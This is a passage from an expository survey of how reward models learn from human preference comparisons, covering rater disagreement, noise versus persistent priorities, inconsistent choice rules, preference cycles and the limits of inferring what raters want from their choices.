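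Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons of chatbot responses from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on all the data isn't told which criterion a rater was using.

The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

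| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two models estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response. One describes the distribution by a mean and variance, and the other gives a probability for each of several fixed scores. The cautious versions judge a response by the bottom one per cent of its distribution, so a response that is excellent on one criterion and terrible on the other gets a low score. Without this caution, the two models preferred the harmful response 30.5 and 32.1 per cent of the time, which was worse than the standard model. The improvement therefore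 depended on the cautious scoring.

The figures, reward models and jailbreak prompts all date from around 2023, so the rates don't describe current systems. The more lasting result is that the models' estimates showed when the training data mixed two objectives. The mean-and-variance model attributed 89 per cent of the variation in scores to the responses themselves when trained on helpfulness alone, 77 per cent when trained on harmlessness alone, and only 53 per cent when trained on both.

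However, a low percentage doesn't show what caused the variation. Careless answers about some responses would also have widened the estimated distributions for those responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues knew that two criteria were involved because they had mixed the data themselves.

### Why anonymous comparisons are not enough

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. This is true even when there are only two types of rater and two outputs.

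If the chatbot can give only A or C, the patients above prefer A 43 per cent of the time. A developer could explain this by supposing that all patients have the same priorities and that C leads by 0.27 points. In fact, 40 per cent of patients put A ahead by 7 points and 60 per cent put C ahead by 2.8, so A leads by 1.12 on average. Both explanations predict the same anonymous answers, but the developer would choose C under the first and A under the second.

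Comparing more outputs can hint that people have different priorities. In the example, patients prefer A to B 46 per cent of the time and B to D 64 per cent of the time. If a single set of Bradley–Terry scores explained both results, patients would prefer A to D 60 per cent of the time, but they do so only 47 per cent of the time. The developer would know that the model was wrong, but not whether patients had different priorities or had the same priorities and made errors that don't follow the logistic curve.

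A developer can learn the average reward if one rater of each type judges every pair. Suppose one patient with w = 1 and another with w = 0.3 each compare A with C. If we keep only the cases where they agree, the odds in favour of A are e raised to the sum of their score differences, 7 − 2.8 = 4.2, or about 67 to 1. Half of that exponent, 2.1, is A's average lead. But these two patients agree only 6 per cent of the time, so the developer has to discard nearly all the data.

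Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons cannot avoid this waste if there are more than three types of rater. They recommend fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, if the developer can tell which type each rater is.

In a test with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length responses, reward models trained on unanimous answers agreed with the average reward in 93.9 per cent of cases, compared with 89.6 per cent for models trained on anonymous answers. The comparison gives the first method an advantage, because the researchers kept sampling answers for each pair until all three types of rater agreed.

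Ranking three outputs is another way to link a person's answers. As Saravanan, Salla and Kota report in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show that binary comparisons can't identify the different preferences in a mixed population, while richer answers such as rankings can. Suppose half of the raters prefer A to B and B to C, and the other half have the reverse preferences. If they compare two outputs at a time, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone guessed. But if they rank all three, the divided group produces only two of the six possible orders, while guessers produce all six equally often.

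A ranking still comes from a single occasion. A rater who was in a hurry and liked whatever was shortest would give a consistent ranking that day, but might give a different one the next. Developers who use rankings to separate stable priorities from noise have to assume something about how errors arise within a ranking.

### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan and colleagues ask what anonymous binary answers can show without assuming that people have scores or follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. There are three simple explanations:

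- Everyone is guessing. Each rater forms a definite judgement, but it is equally likely to go either way each time.
- Two equal groups firmly disagree. Half of the raters would always choose A, and the other half would always choose B.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer, so everyone picks at random.

In their model, each rater has a probability of preferring the first output, a probability of preferring the second, and a probability of having no preference. "No preference" includes ties, refusals and outputs that the rater finds incomparable. Let m be a rater's probability of preferring the first output minus the probability of preferring the second. Three quantities then describe the group:

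- μ, the average of m, is the group's overall preference.
- τ, the variance of m between raters, is the persistent disagreement.
- α is the average probability of having no preference.

If raters who have no preference toss a fair coin, the share of answers favouring the first output is (1 + μ)/2, so the data determine only μ. For an even split, μ = 0, and the three explanations correspond to (τ, α) = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

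Saravanan and colleagues also prove exactly which combinations could produce a given split:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The second limit comes from a bound on each rater's m. If a rater has no preference with probability a, the size of m is at most 1 − a, so m² is also at most 1 − a. Averaging over raters gives μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α.

If 70 per cent of raters choose A, for example, μ is 0.4. Every rater may choose A 70 per cent of the time, which makes τ zero. Alternatively, 70 per cent may always choose A and 30 per cent always choose B, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40 per cent may always choose A while the other 60 per cent have no preference and choose either option with equal probability, which makes α 0.6 and τ 0.24. Many other mixtures would produce the same 70 per cent.

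These explanations call for different responses. If the disagreement is noise, the developer can average it out. If it is persistent, the developer may want to give different users different answers. If raters have no preference, the developer could ask them a clearer question or leave the pair out of the training data. But when two explanations predict the same answers, no test that uses only those answers can be right more than half the time under both, and more data of the same kind would not help.

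### Asking again and letting raters abstain

To measure persistent disagreement, a developer can ask some raters the same question twice. If we count a choice of the first output as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, τ is the covariance between a rater's two answers. Equivalently,

τ = 2 × (how often two different raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer).

Letting raters abstain measures α directly. The table shows why a developer needs both kinds of data.

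| Explanation for an even split | Two raters disagree | One rater's two answers differ | Raters abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is guessing | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups firmly disagree | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated questions cannot distinguish guessing from having no preference. Abstention cannot distinguish guessing from firm disagreement. Together, they determine μ, τ and α.

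Even when people have very different priorities, the variation in their answers can be mostly random error. Suppose half of the patients give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and half give it a weight of 0.3, and they compare A with B. Two patients chosen at random disagree 49 per cent of the time, while a patient asked twice gives different answers 32 per cent of the time. Differences between patients therefore account for about a third of the variance in the answers (τ ≈ 0.34).

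Shirali and colleagues use the same covariance without asking anyone the same question twice. They train a network on pairs of different questions answered by the same person to predict the chance of any two answers occurring together. They then use the network to predict this chance for two identical questions. From this they estimate the variance of the raters' score differences and correct the training of the language model. The method only requires records of which answers came from the same person, but it depends on the network predicting accurately.

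The conversion from answers to scores is also approximate. For the patients comparing A with B, the true variance of the score differences is 1.96, but the formula would give about 1.5 even with perfect data.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's stable preferences. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent would make the disagreement look more persistent than it is. Developers could reduce this problem by leaving a long gap between the two questions, although a rater's priorities might change in the meantime.

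Some raters may abstain to avoid a hard judgement they could have made. The number of abstentions also doesn't show whether raters found the outputs equal or incomparable. Drago and colleagues address that ambiguity by allowing four answers.

### How many repeats are enough

Two answers per rater are enough to define τ, but estimating it for a single question takes many raters. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee a correct decision between averaging, personalising and asking again. If τ and α are each at least 0.1 from the thresholds between these decisions, being 95 per cent confident of the right decision on one question requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers, 61,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 answers with the option to abstain.

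These are cautious guarantees rather than realistic minimums. In simulations with 512 ordinary answers per question and up to 64 of each of the other kinds, the combined data reliably led to the right decision. The simulations use the same assumptions as the proofs, so they don't show how well the method works with real raters. A developer who only wants to know how much disagreement is persistent on average could also pool the disagreement rates over many questions.

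Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider the harder problem of ranking AI models by average reward. They let each user's rewards vary by task and count how many times a user must compare the same two models on the same task. They cite earlier work showing that one comparison per user can be too few, however many users take part.

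The estimates below assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known amount of noise. If a user chooses A in three of four repeats, the usual estimate of A's lead is log(3/1), or 1.10 points. If the user chooses A all four times, the estimate is infinite. Capping the estimates at the largest possible lead keeps them finite but biases them, because it removes errors above the cap and leaves those below it. With capped estimates, halving the smallest gap in average reward that the ranking must detect can require four times as many repeats.

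One of their better estimators replaces the logarithm with harmonic numbers, H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If A wins W of d repeats, its estimated lead is

H_W − H_(d−W),

which gives 0.83 points for three wins out of four and 2.08 for four out of four. With a single answer, the estimate is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so averaging it over users gives only A's win rate, with the same distortion as Borda count. As d grows, the remaining bias shrinks exponentially. Halving the gap that the ranking must resolve therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than this, apart from constant factors.

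The fixed number of repeats can be large if people have very strong preferences. With ten repeats, the harmonic estimate averages 0.99 when the true lead is one point, but only 2.9 when the true lead is seven points. A user with a seven-point lead will almost certainly choose the same output all ten times, and so would many users with smaller leads.

Aiyer and Shao also give a method that randomly varies the number of repeats. A few users may have to answer many times, but the average number of repeats per user and task stays constant however small the gap is. The developer still needs more users to resolve smaller gaps.

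Data from ordinary users seldom include enough repeated answers from the same person. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Cai and Li write that a chatbot company can't require its users to answer the same question again. Companies could more easily ask paid raters to do so.

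### Estimating how reliable each rater is

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) try to find careless raters without asking any question twice. They give each rater s a reliability number β_s between −1 and 1, which multiplies the score differences, as trust does in Hosseini and colleagues' model. A negative number marks a rater who tends to answer the wrong way round. The algorithm estimates the scores and the reliability numbers together, so the developer doesn't need test questions with known answers. It adds an auxiliary variable for each comparison that turns the logistic loss into a quadratic one. It can then alternate between calculating the best reliability numbers for the current scores and the best scores for those reliability numbers.

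This works if everyone would agree on the scores when answering carefully. If they have different priorities, the algorithm can treat a careful rater as malicious. Suppose nearly all patients put a weight of 0.7 on accuracy, so the shared scores rank the answers A, B, D, C. A patient who puts a weight of 0.3 on accuracy ranks them in reverse order. If this patient compares every pair equally often, the best fit for β_s is about −0.8. The algorithm would then treat the patient's preference for C over A as further evidence that A is better.

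Cai and Li also estimate reliability, but they do it from which AI model a user prefers. Each comparison shows one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If p is the chance that an attentive user prefers the stronger model's response, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

A user who picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive with p = 0.6, or mostly clicking at random with η = 0.2 and p = 1. To tell these cases apart, Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that p has the same average for every user and that the developer knows this average, for example from a few dozen expert judgements.

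But this assumption rules out different priorities. If p is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model half of the time, the estimate of η is 0. The user may be clicking at random, or may often prefer the weaker model's plainer wording. If the developer keeps only the answers of users with high estimated attentiveness, the training data may lose an entire group's priorities along with the careless answers.

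Developers can tell these users apart by repeating questions. A person who clicks at random will often contradict their own earlier answer, while a careful person with unusual priorities will do so less often. Developers should also swap the positions of the two responses when they repeat a question, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent.

### Persistent disagreement without different weights

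Even if raters give the same answers every time, they may disagree for reasons other than their weights. Saravanan and colleagues note that a stable difference may come from values, standards of evaluation or interpretations of the task. Two patients with the same weights for accuracy and plainness might still prefer different answers however often the developer asked, because one takes "explain how this drug works" as a question about chemistry and the other as a question about what to expect after taking it.

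A stable mistake can also look like a difference in weights. Suppose a patient with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy doesn't notice the scientific errors in answer C, and would give it 7 for accuracy instead of the pharmacologist's 2. The patient scores C at 7.6 and A at 6.9, and prefers C 67 per cent of the time. An analyst who used the pharmacologist's marks would infer a weight of 0.45, and more repeats would make the analyst more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

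Comparing different pairs can reveal this mistake. With enough answers, the same analyst would infer a weight of 0.7 from the patient's choices between A and B, and 0.2 from the choices between B and C. No single set of weights explains all three results, so something other than the weights must be affecting the choices. This check requires known marks, because a reward model that learns its own features could fit the pattern by adding another feature and giving this patient a large weight on it.

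The check also fails for a bias that affects every pair in the same way. A rater who takes length as a sign of accuracy would make the same choices as one who values length for its own sake. To tell them apart, a developer would have to change what the rater knows and see whether the preference for longer answers remains. For example, the developer could point out which of the longer answers contain errors.

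## Raters who do not weigh criteria consistently

Random error averages out as raters give more answers, but systematic departures from a weighted sum do not, because they push the answers the same way each time. Collecting more data then only makes a developer more confident in the wrong weights.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets was systematic and pushed the results in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters' answers had differed from everyone else's only by random noise, removing them should have changed the averages much less. But they may also have had different priorities, so the shift doesn't prove that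 their answers were mistakes.

### Rules that do not trade off criteria

A rater can depart from a weighted sum without making a mistake, by following another rule. A patient who chooses the most accurate answer with a plainness mark of at least 7 prefers D to both B and C. In a weighted sum, preferring D to B requires w below 1/3, and preferring D to C requires w above 1/2. Fitting a weighted sum therefore means treating one of these preferences as an error, even though the patient would express both again.

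Suppose also that the patient takes the plainer answer when neither qualifies, so the patient's full ranking, from best to worst, is D, C, B, A. A developer who has the pharmacologist's marks could fit the Bradley–Terry model to the patient's choices on all six pairs, allowing only non-negative weights. The best fit puts all the weight on plainness and predicts that the patient will choose D over C only 24 per cent of the time. A chatbot trained on this score would learn to give C, which gets some of the science wrong. The fit would be the same if the patient answered each question a thousand times.

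The psychologist Amos Tversky described a family of such rules in 1972 and called it elimination by aspects. The chooser picks a feature that an option should have, discards every option without it, and repeats this with another feature until one option is left. A patient who first requires plainness of at least 7 discards A and B. If the patient then requires an accuracy mark of at least 3, they discard C too, leaving D. In Tversky's theory the order of the features is partly random, with important features more likely to come early, so the same person may choose differently on another day.

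A reward model that learns its own features can reproduce the patient's ranking of D, C, B, A, since the ranking is consistent. It could, for example, learn a feature that jumps when plainness reaches 7. But the coefficient on that feature would not be an exchange rate, because the patient would give up any amount of accuracy to raise plainness from 6 to 7 and none to raise it from 7 to 8.

### Weights that depend on the options shown

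Huber and colleagues (1982) studied how people's choice between two products changes when a third, the decoy, is added. In their design, as described in *Instructed to Bias* (2023), the decoy is worse in every respect than one of the original two (the target), but not worse in every respect than the other (the competitor). Nobody has a good reason to choose the decoy, yet adding it can make people more likely to choose the target. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

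In the chatbot example, a decoy for A could have marks of 8 and 1. A patient with w = 0.48 slightly prefers C to A, and under the Bradley–Terry model would choose A 43 per cent of the time. The model extends to three options by making each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With the decoy added, it predicts 37 per cent for A, 49 per cent for C and 14 per cent for the decoy. The decoy takes some of A's share in this model, whereas the attraction effect increases A's share. A developer who inferred w from the three-way choice would then conclude that the patient cared more about accuracy than the two-way choice suggested.

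The model makes this prediction because it assumes that a new option leaves the ratio between the other options' probabilities unchanged. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows the assumption fails for text even without a decoy, because many messages mean nearly the same thing. Suppose people are equally likely to choose the messages "dog" and "cat", and a developer adds "feline". People who wanted "dog" will still choose it, so its share should stay at a half, but the model predicts a third for each message. The paper argues that such errors can reward a language model for producing undesirable text.

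The attraction effect does not appear reliably. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites studies in which it was negligible or reversed because of where the decoy stood relative to the other options. In the paper's own experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, and both showed the effect, though not with every decoy. This matters to developers who use AI models as raters, although these two models are now old. Evidence from product choices and from hiring decisions by language models does not establish how strong the effect would be in people rating AI outputs.

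When raters see only two outputs at a time, there is no third output on the screen to act as a decoy. The decoy effect is a bigger concern when developers show several outputs and then split the result into pairwise comparisons, or when a rater has just seen a worse version of one of the two outputs.

### Attention to what is easy to judge

Checking whether an explanation of a drug is accurate takes knowledge and time, but anyone can see whether it is long, confident or neatly formatted. In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one "attribute substitution". Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found something similar in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (2024), where varying how assertive AI outputs sounded skewed how many factual errors raters reported.

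In 2024, LM Arena tried to measure how the length and formatting of responses influence people's votes by adding differences in both to its Bradley–Terry regression. Length had a large effect, though we cannot tell from the regression whether this was a bias.

Attention can also vary with the question, which changes the weights from one pair to the next. Suppose a patient with w = 0.7 can follow the science in half of the questions and judges the other half only on plainness, as if w were 0. If each question has answers with the same marks as A and B, the patient chooses the A-like answer 71 per cent of the time in the first half and 2 per cent of the time in the second, or 36 per cent overall. A developer would infer a weight of 0.49 from these choices. Comparisons between A-like and C-like answers would also give 0.49, which would seem to confirm the estimate. A chatbot trained with this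 weight would give B-like answers to every question, although the patient would want the more accurate ones if able to check them.

### Preference cycles

Some patterns of choice fit no fixed set of weights, whatever the criteria. Suppose a patient chooses the plainer of two answers when their accuracy marks are less than three apart, and the more accurate one otherwise. The patient then prefers C to D, D to B, and B to C. Tversky reported cycles like this in 1969 among people choosing between gambles, although he had selected the participants because they showed signs of such cycles in an earlier session.

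Under a weighted sum with weights w, the three preferences would require

w · (C − D) > 0, w · (D − B) > 0 and w · (B − C) > 0,

where each letter stands for an answer's list of marks. But the three left-hand sides add up to zero, since every answer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cannot all be positive. Adding a criterion makes each list longer and leaves the cancellation intact, so no number of extra criteria can help. The same reasoning rules out any reward model that gives each output one fixed score. Fitted to these three comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model would give B, C and D equal scores and treat a perfectly predictable patient as someone tossing a coin.

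A developer has to look for cycles in one person's answers at a time, because majority votes can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. For example, if three raters rank three outputs XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

A developer could explain the patient's cycle by letting w differ between pairs. Any w below 1/3 gives the preferences for C over D and D over B, and any w above 3/7 gives the preference for B over C. But this approach can explain any answers unless something limits how the weights may change.

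### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this problem. Their argument has the following steps:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.
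2. The most an observer could learn from behaviour is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation.
3. For any reward, some planner would produce that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and follows the policy anyway. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
4. The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest combination of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination.
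5. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can calculate the policy from them in one short step, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy itself.
6. Three absurd combinations are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. In the last, the person wants to do anything else, and always fails.
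7. Any sensible combination has an opposite, with the reward reversed and a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The two are about equally simple.
8. A sensible account of a person's wants and mistakes contains a great deal of information that is not in the policy, so it is more complex than the absurd accounts.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd accounts. It can't even rule out that the patient who picks D wants inaccurate, jargon-filled answers and keeps choosing badly. An observer who can't rule out any reward can't choose a safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a system does, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

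Simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would rig the result, and define a reasonable language as one that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

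Step 8 is the weakest step, and they call it a conjecture. They point out that a bias is much easier to recognise than to specify. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, but a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's views of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. If someone found a short theory of human error, step 8 would fail but step 7 would still stand, and simplicity would still not show whether people want the things they pursue or the opposite.

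### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. The Bradley–Terry model includes one such assumption, that a rater is more likely to choose the output with the higher value, which rules out the reversed account. But a reward model that can give any output any score comes close to another of the absurd accounts, since it treats whatever raters consistently choose as what they want.

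A developer could instead assume that raters are roughly rational and estimate their biases from data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour in several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

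Prior knowledge of raters' biases can help a great deal. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that biases did far less harm to the inferred reward than wrongly assuming that people made only random errors. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An observer who assumes that the person saw both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

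In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study people who divide a reward t steps away by 1 + t. They prove that even an observer who knows how such a person discounts the future generally can't infer enough from their behaviour to identify the best policy for them. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. At the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

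Evidence about how someone reached a decision can settle questions that the decision leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. She calls in both cases, but an observer who knew how she had judged her chances could tell which she wanted.

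For raters, the closest equivalent is a written explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used people's critiques to train AI judges that explain their verdicts. They found that 20 to 30 per cent of the correct verdicts from leading judges came with flawed critiques. A judge with two possible answers can easily be right for the wrong reason. Rewarding the judges for making the same main points as people, as well as for reaching the right verdict, made their verdicts more accurate.

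A patient who writes "B was too technical" gives a developer reason to suspect that the patient has a minimum standard for plainness, which the choice alone would not suggest. But people's explanations may be wrong too. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people make moral judgements quickly and automatically, and mostly use conscious reasoning to justify them afterwards.

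### How far small errors in the rater model matter

No model of raters will be exactly right, so Hong and colleagues ask how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They study people who demonstrate a task rather than compare outputs, and assume that the correct model would identify the reward uniquely.

Their first theorem shows that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. It applies to any assumed model and any set of demonstrations in which actions can vary continuously. However small an error we allow in the model, a person could exist who differs from it by less than that, whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, and whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

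Such a person would be very odd. The proof changes their behaviour only at the precise actions in the data, like a driver who often turns the wheel by 31.4 degrees but hardly ever by 31.3 or 31.5. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at or above a fixed rate c as the reward's parameters change. They then prove that

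expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × the model's error,

where the model's error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

The constant c matters as much as the model's error, as two comparisons show. A patient with w = 0.7 chooses A over C 94.3 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If a small bias lowered this by one percentage point, the inferred weight would fall only to 0.69. If the developer instead pairs B with an answer marked 5 and 4.9, the patient chooses B 73.7 per cent of the time, and a bias that raised this by one point would move the inferred weight from 0.7 to about 0.2. The probability hardly depends on w for this pair, so c is tiny and the guarantee is almost useless. Pairs in which one output is better on both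 criteria therefore make the inferred weights sensitive to small biases as well as imprecise.

In the experiments, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control over events, or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers made the assumed model more like the real players. The only unknown in this test was the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler than a rater's criteria. The condition also has to hold for people's real behaviour, which the developer doesn't know.

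### Judging decisions by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a better model for raters who compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments. Reward learning usually assumes that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues assume instead that people prefer the one with less regret, meaning that it departs less from the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

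regret = value of the starting point − (rewards in the segment + value of the end point),

where the value of a point is the total reward that someone could collect from there by acting perfectly.

Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for every step and 50 for reaching its destination. It starts ten steps away, so its starting point has a value of 40. In one segment it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Each segment has a total reward of −2, so a model based on the sum predicts an even split. The end points have values of 42 and 38, so the regrets are 0 and 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the segment towards the destination 98 per cent of the time.

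When outcomes are uncertain, raters in the regret model judge the decision rather than the luck, so buying a lottery ticket remains a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, while comparisons based on the sum of rewards sometimes do not. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no preference between segments of equal length under the sum model, but it raises the van's reward per step from −1 to 1, so the van would do best by never arriving.

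Knox and colleagues tested the models on people by teaching participants a delivery game in which each event had a stated value in dollars, then collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the sum model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Rewards learned with the regret model led to nearly optimal behaviour more often when there was little data. Both models succeeded with enough data, although some of the comparisons had been collected specifically to help the sum model. Knox and colleagues knew the true reward because they had taught it, so they could isolate how people turn known criteria into choices, which researchers can seldom do with raters of text.

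The regret model assumes that raters recognise good behaviour, which is less likely on subjects they don't know well. It also gives each segment a single number, so it can't explain a preference cycle any better than the sum can.

For chatbots, the change mainly affects how the learned score is interpreted. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that developers usually treat each response as a complete task, which makes both models lead to the same training algorithm. But if raters judge by regret, the learned score measures how far a response falls short of the best one available at that point in the conversation. A developer who wanted a chatbot to plan over several turns would need to know which kind of score they had.

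### Changing how raters answer

Developers can also try to make raters fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in tasks like the delivery game. Showing participants each segment's regret or total reward made their answers follow the chosen model closely, but this requires knowing the reward already. Training participants to apply a model also worked well. But in a follow-up that trained participants in one task and tested them in another, the training had no effect for one of the models, perhaps because it had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question helped only in some settings.

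The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. For chatbots, a developer could train raters to mark accuracy and plainness separately before choosing, which might stop them from judging by length. But it would be a mistake to train the patient who insists on a plainness mark of 7 to trade plainness against accuracy, because the patient's choices would then fit a weighted sum better but reflect their wishes less accurately.

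### Weights that improve on people's decisions

Kitaoka's method in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* avoids modelling people's mistakes altogether. It looks for weights whose best option is at least as good as the observed decision on every criterion. For each decision, it minimises

the best score available − the best score among options at least as good as the decision on every criterion.

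This loss is zero if some option with the highest score also matches or beats the decision on every criterion.

Suppose a patient overlooks B and picks an answer marked 5 for accuracy and 6 for plainness. An ordinary inverse method chooses the weights that make this answer as close to optimal as possible. It returns w = 3/7, because it treats the lost mark for accuracy as evidence that the patient cares less about accuracy. At that weight B and C tie, so the chatbot might give C, which is much less accurate than the patient's own choice. Kitaoka's loss is zero for every w from 3/7 to 4/7, and strictly between those limits B is the only best answer.

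The method needs to know the available options and their marks on every criterion, and it allows only non-negative weights. Options can be discrete, but the computer must be able to find the best one both among all the options and among those that match or beat the decision. Kitaoka also proves a guarantee for new cases drawn from the same distribution as the observed ones. It covers any weights that succeed on all the observed decisions, meaning that in each case they make a single option best and this option matches or beats the decision on every criterion. With N observed decisions, d criteria and at most κ possible best options in each case, the chance that such weights will fail on a new case is at most

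(2/N) · [d log₂(2eNκ²/d) + log₂(2/β)]

with probability at least 1 − β. For two criteria, four options and 1,000 decisions, this is about 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Kitaoka compared the new loss with the usual one on five problems, using three optimisation algorithms for each, and the new loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gains came in a packing problem where Kitaoka simulated decisions by randomly worsening optimal ones. With one algorithm, the new loss gave weights that beat every observed decision in 76 to 98 per cent of runs, depending on the number of criteria, while the usual loss did so in at most 16 per cent. Other tests used real data on films and academic citations, but none used people's comparisons of AI outputs.

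Success in these tests is weak evidence of what the decision makers wanted. For one class of problems, Kitaoka proves that equal weights achieve a loss of zero whatever the decisions were.

The method also can't correct every mistake. A patient might pick C without noticing its scientific errors. Because no other answer is at least as good as C on both criteria, the method then requires weights that select C, and so preserves the mistake. If the patient picks D, the method finds no weights that select it, because D is efficient but unsupported. No single answer could satisfy both a rater who chose A and one who chose C, since it would need marks of at least 9 on both criteria.

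Raters' comparisons do not suit the method well because they come without marks or a list of possible outputs, and because the method would ignore the output each rater rejected. The example answers that people write for the instruction-following step of training might suit it better. If a pharmacologist marked those answers and a set of alternatives from the chatbot for accuracy and plainness, a developer could look for weights that select an alternative at least as accurate and as plain as each human answer.
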